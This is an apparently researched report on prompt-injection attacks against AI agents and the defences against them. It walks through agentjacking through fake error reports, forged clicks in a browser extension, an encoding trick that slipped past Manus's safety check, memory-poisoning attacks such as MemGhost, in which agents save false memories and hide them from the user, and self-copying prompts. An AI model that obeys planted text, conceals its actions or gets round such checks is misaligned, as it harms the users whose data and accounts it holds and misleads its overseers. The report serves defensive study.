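Here A is the number of attempts that reach agents, s the share that hijack one, d the share of hijackings that do damage, n the share of damaging cases that someone traces to the agent, and p the share of traced cases that become public. Suppose A is one million, s is 0.1%, d is 5%, n is 10% and p is 20%. Then 50 users suffer harm and one case becomes public. If A is 10,000, s is still 0.1%, d is 20%, n is 50% and p is 100%, one case also becomes public, but only two users suffer harm. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small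 number of public cases is compatible with very different amounts of damage.

One common explanation is that few agents have had access to anything valuable, which makes d small and gives criminals little reason to try. Google writes that compromised AI systems in the past often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. This explanation is getting weaker. In a Menlo report on consumers quoted by TechRadar, 36% had given an agent access to their email and 20% to financial accounts, though the figures don't distinguish agents that can only read from those that can send or pay. In August 2026, Binance launched a service that lets agents trade on customers' accounts. According to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), the service has no built-in loss limits, and customers have to set their own.

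Criminals also have easier methods, which keeps A small. Proofpoint suggests that they have little incentive to change while deceiving people still works so well. The company calls this speculation, but it fits the Binance theft, in which attackers spent months deceiving employees by conventional means and got $6.3 billion. This lack of incentive would also explain why the web scans found so few serious attempts, although those scans didn't cover the channels where a profitable attack is most likely.

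Poor detection would make the number of known cases small, because a hijacked agent can conceal what it did. In the Binance case, an AI tool's involvement took days to emerge. The day after the theft, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported no evidence of AI in the attack. Four days later, Binance disclosed the role of its internal tool. A small company with a leaked mailbox would probably never investigate that thoroughly.

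Finally, victims may keep quiet. Segal notes that an employee may delay reporting an infection if that means admitting they did a job interview on a work computer, and companies also have reasons to avoid embarrassment. Anonymous polls can't show how much harm has gone unpublished, because their figures for prompt injection seem to include failed attempts.

### What evidence would tell these explanations apart?

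Counts of hostile email would help most. Large mail providers could search incoming messages for hidden instructions and publish the results, as Google did for web pages. Researchers could also run decoy inboxes, each with an agent that appears to control something, such as a bank account or only a calendar. If the decoys with a bank account attracted many attacks and those with only a calendar attracted few, agents' limited access would be a good explanation for why there are so few victims. If even the decoys with a bank account attracted almost no attacks, criminals probably prefer other methods.

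The trend over time would also help separate these two explanations. Agents are gaining access to more email and money, so attacks should increase if limited access was holding criminals back. If attacks stay rare while deceiving people remains profitable, the easier routes are the more likely reason.

Testing for poor detection requires looking for attacks that the victims haven't noticed. Companies could take a random sample of their agents' tool-call logs and look for actions that no user's request explains, such as sending a file to an unfamiliar address. This would miss many attacks that use false data. Companies could also store a decoy password where only their agent can read it. Any attempt to log in with that password would show that something has leaked through the agent.

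If attacks are under-reported, confidential records would contain more of them than public records do. Insurers and firms that investigate breaches see cases that never reach the press, and they could publish anonymized totals of cases in which planted text made an agent act. The totals would need to separate actual losses from blocked attempts.

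## What damage can be done through an agent's tools and permissions?

A hijacked agent can do whatever its tools and permissions allow, so the damage depends mostly on what its owner has connected to it. In demonstrations from 2026, researchers got agents to run outside code on developers' machines, start reading private mail, and message all of a user's contacts. Removing access, or locking the agent's plan before it reads anything, prevents much of this. But the strictest designs also stop agents from doing much of their ordinary work.

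### Whose authority is the agent using?

A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. A stranger who writes to the inbox assistant has no right to read the user's mail, but the assistant does. If the stranger's email gets the assistant to forward a contract, the mail server sends it because the assistant's login is valid. Every permission check works as intended, but the checks only identify the program making the request, not the person behind it.

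A limit on what an agent may do is also weak if the agent can ask another program to do the same thing. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes experiments by the security company Zenity with Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent. The researchers got Atlas to put a tablet in the cart of a logged-in Amazon account, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from paying. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did.

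### Three conditions for serious harm

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses an inbox assistant to explain when a hijacking can do serious harm. The assistant needs three properties at once:

- it processes untrusted content, such as mail from strangers
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is similar but covers only data theft, whereas Meta's third property also includes deleting a file or making a payment. Meta's rule is that an agent should have at most two of the three properties within a session. If a task needs all three, the agent should be subject to human supervision or another reliable check.

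A developer could restrict whose mail the inbox assistant reads, its access to private mail, or its ability to send mail. An assistant that reads only mail from trusted senders never sees a stranger's email, but it can't handle an enquiry from a new customer, and an attacker might take over a trusted sender's account. An assistant without access to private mail would be safe but nearly useless, although the same restriction suits an agent that researches the web in a browser with no logged-in accounts. The most practical option is usually to let the assistant read everything but send mail only to approved recipients or after the user has checked the draft.

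Developers can easily overlook a route by which an agent can leak data. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a flaw in the email app Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted message could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's Google Form. The assistant could do this without sending any mail because the app loaded images from Google's document site, and a form on that site records data placed in the web address of a request. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

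Meta supports its rule with worked examples rather than test results. It also acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent mistakes the agent makes without an attacker, or lesser harms such as a false summary.

### A fake error report that runs code

Many software companies use a service called Sentry to collect error reports from their apps. In June 2026 Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, showed that outsiders could use Sentry to reach developers' coding agents, an attack it calls "agentjacking". Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, gives the steps:

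1. The attacker copies a Sentry key from the code of a company's website. The key only permits sending reports, so Sentry's documentation treats it as safe to publish.
2. The attacker uses the key to send a fake error report. The report contains a command, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent fetches the fake report through Sentry's MCP server.
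4. The agent mistakes the command for Sentry's guidance and runs it with all of the developer's privileges.

In Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the command installs a software package that the attacker controls. The package can then copy cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code repositories. This damage was possible because the agent had permission to run commands under the developer's account, since the public key only let the attacker give the agent text to read.

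Tenet reports an 85% success rate across agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and says it found 2,388 exposed organisations. It counts organisations whose published key would let someone submit a fake error report, but many of them may have no agent that reads those reports. Accounts of the tests differ. Tenet describes more than 100 agents acting on fake errors in controlled testing, while SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that assistants at more than 100 companies ran the test code. Without a clear count of attempts, the 85% is hard to compare with benchmark results.

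According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry declined to fix the problem at its root, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one particular string. An attacker can get around such a filter by changing the string. Tenet released a tool to reduce the risk. Developers can get more durable protection by running the agent's commands in a sandbox that contains no keys and can install only approved packages.

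### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, works inside the user's browser, where her accounts are already logged in. In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that another extension could give Claude arbitrary instructions through the claude.ai website, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. In May, Anthropic limited such requests to nine fixed tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that other extensions could still request those tasks.

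Manifold Security then found a way to trigger the nine tasks. The Hacker News (2026) checked the extension's code and confirmed the mechanism:

1. The user installs a rogue extension that has permission to run scripts on claude.ai.
2. The rogue extension adds a button to the page and labels it with one of the nine tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.
3. A script clicks the button. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome didn't check.
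4. Claude opens with the task loaded. By default, it asks the user for approval first. If she has turned on "Act without asking", it starts reading immediately.

This attack uses no hidden text, and it worked with every Claude model that Manifold tried. The extension's access to logged-in accounts made it possible, and the "Act without asking" setting removed the last safeguard, the user's approval. The Hacker News doesn't describe a step that sends the mail to the attacker, who would still need a way to get it out.

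Manifold proposed a one-line fix that rejects clicks generated by scripts. It reported the flaw on 21 May, but the code was unchanged in the 7 July version, and there was no patch as of 14 July. Users could protect themselves by turning off "Act without asking" and removing extensions they didn't trust.

*Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) distinguishes bugs, which a vendor can fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which would remain even if every bug were fixed. In an example from Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, researchers used instructions hidden in one email to take over a user's accounts on several platforms.

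### An email that became a program

The Manus agent, which ran a disguised program from an email while trying to decode it, had a different weakness. It had caught the hidden instruction in Salt Labs' first email, but the researchers, quoted by TechRadar, said the agent was already trying to follow it when a security mechanism interrupted. The mechanism worked only if it recognised the action as dangerous, so the researchers looked for an encoding that would hide the danger.

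The attackers first tried Base64, a common way to write data as plain text, and then a rare JavaScript encoding, which worked. Text in this encoding is itself a program, and running it is an easy way to decode it. Manus had permission to run code while handling untrusted mail, so when it tried to read the message, it ran the attackers' program.

The harmless test program didn't show how much a criminal could have taken. Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks* suggests the potential damage was large, because Manus has full control of its sandbox, unrestricted network access and connections to services such as GitHub and the payment company Stripe. Adversa AI sells AI security and assigned the risk scores itself. The company behind Manus has blocked this attack, though TechRadar doesn't explain how. A general fix would be to let the agent run unfamiliar code only in a sandbox with no network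 access or connected accounts.

### What one key opens

An agent needs credentials, such as a password, token or API key, to use other systems. The simplest arrangement is to let it use the user's own login or a key that stays valid for months. An attacker who hijacks the agent once can then reach everything the login or key opens, including systems unrelated to the task.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) instead recommends short-lived credentials that each work on one system for one kind of action. A user's request creates a task token, which records who asked, which agent is acting and for what purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for a credential, and the system it works on checks the authorisation again before acting. The credential stays out of the model's context, so planted text can't make the model reveal it.

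A credential's short lifetime and narrow scope protect against different attacks. A stolen key that expires in an hour is less useful to a thief than one that lasts a year. But a hijacked agent can misuse its credential within seconds, so only a narrow scope limits the damage. An inbox assistant whose token permits only reading mail and saving drafts can't delete anything, however long the token lasts.

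The right scope for an agent's permissions can be hard to express in software. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a subscription that is about to lapse. The vendor and amount may both be approved, but renewal means signing a new contract, which nobody authorised. Willison (2025) suggests a simpler limit for coding agents, giving them keys only to test accounts with strict spending caps.

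There is some data on how much access people give their agents, but it comes from companies with products to sell. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic published these figures to support an automated replacement for approval prompts.

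A report by the security vendor Menlo, quoted by TechRadar, found that 33% of consumers surveyed had given an agent access to their web browser. An agent can reach more through a browser with logged-in accounts than through a single connection to email or a calendar. The survey can't establish how much of the access people granted was required for their tasks.

### Narrower permissions and sandboxes

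Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary app, because an app does a fixed set of things and a developer can list the permissions it needs, while an agent's needs depend on each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change, but the agent's context now contains text from strangers that could influence the new permissions. Clearing the context would be safer, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

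Rules also have to apply to actions that are specific enough to allow or forbid. A rule about mouse clicks is useless because a click could open a menu or buy a tablet. Christodorescu and colleagues point to a system called ceLLMate, which instead checks the web requests that clicks produce.

Even well-chosen permissions would leave many attacks possible. Christodorescu and colleagues matched 11 attacks on real products to the security principles they violated. Four violated least privilege, while most involved information flowing somewhere it shouldn't have, often through access the agent needed for its work.

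Sandboxes block whole categories of files and network addresses, so they don't require predicting the task as precisely. They would have stopped the theft of credentials in Anthropic's internal phishing exercise. However, each new capability needs configuring, which is why Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". A sandbox also protects only what is outside it. Manus ran in one, but it had open network access and connected accounts, so the sandbox could do little to contain an attack.

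### Why people approve dangerous actions

Approval prompts are meant to catch whatever gets past the other limits, but they fail if the user sees too little to judge the request. Claude for Chrome once asked users to confirm a click without naming the button. LayerX found a worse problem in the same extension. The extension did not tie each approval to a specific action, so a script could forge the user's consent by repeatedly sending "Yes, proceed". Approval can also come too late. OpenAI notes that approving or rejecting an outgoing message doesn't undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive records.

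People also approve agents' actions by habit. Anthropic reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is only weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

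Anthropic's classifier, which reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught only six commands that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. The classifier seems to block little legitimate work. In its engineering post on auto mode, Anthropic reports that it blocked about 0.4% of harmless actions in real use.

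The classifier helps most when the model itself is vulnerable to injection. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, injection attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's version of automatic review. Attacks on recent Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time without review and never with it.

Anthropic's browser extension switched to the same kind of automatic approval in August. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that attacks by professional red-teamers succeeded 3.8% of the time against Opus 5 without safeguards and never with them. The success rate against Fable 5 with safeguards was 0.3%. The classifier compares each action with what the user asked for, so it would probably do little against a forged click, which supplies a false request.

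### Choosing actions before reading

A stricter approach prevents untrusted text from choosing any of the agent's actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. CaMeL uses two models. A planning model sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program that lists every tool call in advance. A quarantined model reads the outside content but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

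Suppose the user asks the inbox assistant to summarise the weekend's mail and send the summary to her colleague Julie. The planning model writes a program that searches the inbox, has the quarantined model summarise the results, and sends the summary to Julie. A stranger's email may contain an instruction to forward everything to another address, but the program has no such step, and the email can't add one. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the email doesn't help the attacker.

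The email can still make the summary false. If the plan includes a choice, such as replying only to urgent messages, the email can also influence which branch the program takes. If the plan takes a recipient's address from an email, the attacker can supply the address. So CaMeL also lets developers set rules for how data may be used, for example that private information may go only to people already entitled to see it.

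Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without such data rules, in systems where several agents divide the work. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, averaged over five models, and all the remaining successful attacks involved text that one agent had passed to another. In a separate test of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL could do little to improve those two models' results on the attack test, because attacks succeeded only 1.5% and 0% of the time without it. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and a determined attacker would probably succeed more often against the undefended models.

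The loss is much greater when an agent can't know its steps in advance. An agent that is paying a known bill can plan to read the file and send the money. An agent that is shopping online may discover halfway through that the shop has emailed a one-time code, which it needs to fetch. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks that all require such changes of plan and include helpful instructions from third parties. They compared several defences that restrict an agent's actions:

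| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter (hides tools the task doesn't seem to need) | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Progent (updates tool permissions during the task) | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT (starts with a plan and checks departures from it) | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
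| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The task completion figures come from runs with no attack. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. DRIFT stopped nearly all the attacks and kept more than half of the agents' usefulness. Li and colleagues chose older models because developers have probably trained newer ones against this well-known style of attack. They also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, so the results don't show how much of the lost usefulness a person's help would recover.

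AgentDyn's tasks are an extreme case for a design that fixes its plan in advance, because all of them require a change of plan. In AgentDojo, an older benchmark on which CaMeL did well, about 6% do (6 of 97 tasks). If such tasks make up a share *q* of an agent's work, and the design fails them but completes a share *u* of the rest, it completes *u*(1 − *q*) overall. An inbox assistant that mostly summarises mail is probably closer to AgentDojo, and a shopping agent to AgentDyn.

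Simpler defences can look better when both security and task completion are considered. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences on newly generated attacks, which succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence. With CaMeL, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. The reported rates are all multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had as few as 40 cases, and the two defences would then differ by only two successful attacks. PromptArmor can only stop attacks it recognises, so its result may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

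Strict rules can also make an agent less useful without making it more secure if its tools are too broad. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that work through a command line. Progent reduced their usefulness by 64–75% on three of four models. A simplified version of CaMeL, which only checked commands against rules drawn from the user's request, barely changed the attack success rate. This is probably because a command line can do almost anything, so rules about commands do little to limit their effects. These results apply to the adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL, not the full designs.

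For tasks that no one can plan in advance, Meta suggests changing the agent's permissions partway through. An agent could research the open web with no access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. Instructions it picked up on the web might still distort its work, but it couldn't send the files to an attacker.

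## Can an attack persist in an agent's memory or spread to other agents?

An attack can persist in an agent's memory. In tests from 2026, a single document or email was often enough to plant a false entry that changed what an agent did in a later session. There is much less evidence about attacks that spread from one agent to another. The clearest finding outside research settings is that companies have tried to plant recommendations for themselves in assistants' memories.

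### How a stranger's text becomes a stored fact

Agents have three main kinds of memory. *Saved notes* are facts about the user and the user's preferences. *Task records* are earlier requests and the steps the agent took, which it uses as examples for similar requests. A *searchable document store* contains material such as company manuals, and the harness fetches passages from it that match the request.

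*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes the process with two formulas:

- Writing: Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)
- Retrieving: cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

After each session, an agent with persistent memory updates that memory by combining it with a record of everything that happened in the session. Before each session, the agent retrieves the stored entries that suit the user's new request. An attacker who controls one tool result in one session gets text into that session's record. The text can then enter the agent's memory, and later the context of any future session, without further action by the attacker.

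Retrieval usually doesn't filter out such entries. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that retrieval ranks memories by similarity to the request and never checks whether they are trustworthy.

The delay makes the attack harder to investigate and to test for. The log of the later session shows only an agent following its own notes. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks, in which checks on individual steps could miss attacks that took effect only in later interactions. In April 2026 Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks across sessions, but researchers have since published several.

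### AgentPoison: entries that wait for a trigger

In an early attack design, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, targeted agents that look up similar past cases before acting. Such an agent converts each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then retrieves the stored entries closest to the request. The attack has three steps:

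1. The attacker searches for a trigger, a short phrase that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space.
2. The attacker adds a few entries to the store. Each contains the trigger and an example of a harmful action, such as a driving agent making a sudden stop.
3. When a request contains the trigger, the closest entries are the attacker's, and the model imitates them. Other requests retrieve normal entries, so the agent seems to work properly.

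The attack worked with only a few poisoned entries. The researchers added 20 to a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences and four to a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages. Across these agents and a healthcare agent, about 81% of requests containing the trigger retrieved only poisoned entries, and about 63% ended in the harmful outcome. The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate rather than the rate of harm. The 63% may also include ordinary mistakes, because with one model the healthcare agent reached the harmful outcome in 65.6% of cases but chose the attacker's action in only 21.5%.

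AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write to the store, which is plausible if the store copies pages that anyone can edit. But it also assumes that the user's request contains the trigger, and an outsider has no obvious way to make someone else type an unusual phrase.

### MINJA: planting entries by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that removes both requirements. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send the agent requests and read its answers. The attack does require the agent to keep all users' task records in one shared memory.

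Suppose the attacker wants a medical agent to fetch patient B's records whenever someone asks about patient A.

1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data is now stored under B.
2. The agent reasons from this claim and looks up B. The harness stores the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker repeats the process with shorter and shorter versions of the claim. The agent retrieves its own earlier records as examples, so it keeps looking up B even after the claim has gone.
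4. The memory now contains an innocent question about A with reasoning that leads to B. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves this record and makes the same substitution.

On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended false reasoning, as did 76.8% of later test queries about the victim. The rate for test queries ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% in a simulated web shop.

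The memories in these tests started out empty or with four records, which helped the attacker. When the researchers raised the number of other users' queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on the same hospital records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% on two other datasets, so a fuller memory doesn't reliably protect an agent. A real system could have many thousands of records, far more than the memories in any of these tests.

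Giving each user a separate memory blocks the basic MINJA attack. Dong and colleagues say an attacker could still take over the victim's account, but that is much harder than opening their own.

### One document, a later session

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for requiring access to the memory store or to the agent itself. Newer attacks only require the attacker to write something that the agent will read.

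In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. The instructions made an assistant save a false memory about its user, for example that she always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The researchers developed a reusable template that works with many documents and false memories. They then opened a new session without the document and gave the assistant another task.

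The table shows results for false memories meant to change an agent's actions. The last two columns cover later tasks on a related subject.

| Model | False memory saved | Retrieved, if saved | Acted on, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
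| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

An attack's overall chance of success is roughly the product of the three columns. For Sonnet 4.6 this is 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 3.7%. The rate is low almost entirely because of the first stage, since the model acted on most of the false memories it retrieved. When Pulipaka and colleagues measured the whole chain, between 3.0% and 66.0% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. For tasks on unrelated subjects, the rate was at most 5%.

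False preferences and beliefs were easier to plant than instructions for action. Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of the false preferences and beliefs, and GPT-5.5 saved 99.8%. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories in harnesses modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, so the harness also affects how many are saved.

The researchers also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 worked on each, so the problem exists in real products. But they had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so a new attack would probably work less often.

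### MemGhost: one email and no visible trace

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao et al., July 2026) demonstrated MemGhost, a similar attack delivered by email. The main target was OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that keeps its memory in text files. According to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), one false memory was that the user's daily transfer limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000.

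The attacker in this scenario sends only one email and gets no feedback from the victim's agent. To prepare, the researchers ran their own imitation of a personal agent and trained a small language model to write emails to it. They rewarded the model when the agent saved the false memory without revealing this in its reply to the user.

They then tested the emails on 56 new cases. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the memory, hid it from the user and behaved differently in a later session. The success rate was 87.5% against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 71.4% against an agent that used Sonnet 4.6 and Anthropic's software for building agents. A plain request to save the memory silently never worked on either agent.

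Those rates are for background runs, in which the agent checks the inbox on a schedule, often without messaging the user. When the user asked for the check, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%.

The attack was much harder to conceal when the user's request also told the agent to report what it had checked and done. The rate of complete success against OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. Against Sonnet 4.6, it fell only to 23.2%. OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the report and delete the entry.

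In the background runs, Sonnet 4.6 saved 73.2% of MemGhost's false memories, compared with 6.5% of the action instructions in Pulipaka's tests. The two tests used different false memories and memory software, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that a model's resistance to one attack is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

The tests began with the hostile email already in the inbox, so they don't show how many such emails a spam filter would stop. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test how long a false memory lasts over weeks of use, when an agent may merge or rewrite its notes. Neither study covers the models released in late 2026.

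### Companies that want to be remembered

Microsoft (2026) found attempts outside research settings to influence AI assistants' memories. Over 60 days, its security team examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and identified 50 different such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services.

Most of these prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. This is a direct prompt injection. The instruction arrives in the user's own message, so ranking instructions by source doesn't stop it.

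All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Makers of free tools for creating such buttons advertise the buttons as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Microsoft compares the practice to adware and to tricks for raising a site's rank in search results.

This is good evidence that companies are trying to poison memories, but not that they are succeeding. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked or whether any assistant gave biased advice as a result. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

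The motive was marketing, so the direct harm may be small. But a later attacker could exploit an assistant's memory that a site is trustworthy. Microsoft warns that the assistant may also trust the site's comments, which anyone can post.

### Recording where a memory came from

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that defences against ordinary injection only partly protect against memory poisoning. In MemGhost's tests, the DataSentinel scanner missed 91.6% of the hostile emails. AgentDoG, which reviews everything an agent did during a task, missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on the agent built with Anthropic's software.

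A more specific defence stores the origin of each memory, called its *provenance*, and gives less weight to entries from untrusted sources. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested this on small models that can run on a user's device. About 80% of injections succeeded without provenance, but none succeeded with it, whether the attacker planted two entries or fifteen. Some injections succeeded again when attackers could forge an entry's origin.

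It is hard to keep information labeled with its original source as it moves. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gave a coding assistant a false claim from the web that a project had switched to a different database. An ordinary memory accepted the claim every time, while a memory that considered the claim's source never did. But when the claim came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's text, the second memory also accepted it every time. Tracing the claim through the tool to its original source brought the attack's success rate back to zero.

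This protection can also cause errors. When the web supplied a true correction, the memory that considered provenance answered incorrectly, while the ordinary one answered correctly. An inbox assistant would often face this problem, because strangers' emails contain facts worth remembering, such as a client's new address. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that attack success rates don't measure how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness. The results on provenance come from small, artificial tests.

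*MemLineage* (2026) stores a cryptographically signed record of each memory entry's origin and the earlier entries it was based on. In one of its tests, an agent summarises an outside company's document in the first session and retrieves only the summary in the second. The summary would otherwise look like the agent's own work, but the record links it to the outside document, so the harness can refuse to let it trigger a sensitive action. No attack in the paper's main set of tests succeeded against this design.

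A signature proves who wrote a memory entry but not that the entry is true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a hijacked plugin with permission to write to memory would produce false entries with valid signatures.

Provenance is most useful when it limits how an agent can use a memory. An assistant could use a fact from a stranger's email to answer a question, but ask the user before relying on it to make a payment. Zhang and colleagues recommend an earlier check, in which the user confirms sensitive entries before the agent saves them.

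### Looking for traces of poisoning

Other defences look for signs of an attack in the text, in the stored entries or in the model's internal activity.

Dong and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for MINJA's attack queries. With an instruction written for the medical agent, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 attack queries on one set of hospital records, but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of the hospital queries and 53 of the shopping ones. However, it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless hospital queries, which would make the agent almost unusable.

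Pulipaka and colleagues instead changed the assistant's standing instructions, using an automated search to find wording that would stop it from saving memories planted in documents. The new wording cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved planted false preferences and beliefs from 95.0% to 6.2%, and the models still saved memories when users asked them to. But after the attackers adapted to the wording, Kimi's rate rose to 64.6%. GPT-5.5's rate was 1.2% before the attackers adapted and 15.2% afterwards.

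*MemPoison* (2026) finds a similar weakness in defences that check entries before storing them. These defences work much less well against attacks that do more than write a plain false entry, such as those that combine several entries or lie dormant until a certain context appears.

Signs of poisoning may be harder to disguise inside the model. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models as they read clean and poisoned documents. Given one of each, the best classifiers ranked the poisoned document as more suspicious 93–99% of the time. The classifiers need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model can't use them without the developer's help.

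Many more defences have been proposed than tested. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack on agents, but the safeguard's effectiveness against that attack had been directly assessed in only 278 of them.

### From one agent to the next

An attack can spread when one agent's output becomes another's input, as it does when agents divide up a task, share a memory, or write to people who have their own agents. If the inbox assistant replies to a client, the client's assistant may read the reply and save part of it.

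A *self-copying prompt* exploits this by instructing the agent to include the prompt in whatever it writes. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated one in a laboratory and named it Morris II, after an early internet worm. A hostile email containing the prompt entered an assistant's document store. When the assistant retrieved the email to draft a reply, it copied the prompt and private data into the reply. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply and could repeat the process.

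Whether such a prompt keeps spreading depends on two numbers. Let m be the number of other agents that read each compromised agent's output, and p the share of those agents that copy the prompt onwards. Each compromised agent then compromises an average of

R = m × p

others, and the prompt spreads widely only if R is greater than 1. If p were 0.07%, the rate at which single hijacking attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark, each agent would have to reach more than 1,400 others. If p were 50%, three would be enough. That is closer to the rate at which proven attacks worked again in Gray Swan's competition. Neither figure measures copying, so they only illustrate how much depends on whether the attacker has found a prompt that works reliably.

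Memory can increase m. An agent that forgets the prompt after one session may pass it on once, while one that has saved it could include it in messages for weeks.

There is less evidence on attacks spreading between agents than on attacks against single agents. Only four of the 98 sources in Truong-Le and colleagues' review came from their search for attacks on groups of agents, and the MemGhost tests covered one agent with one user.

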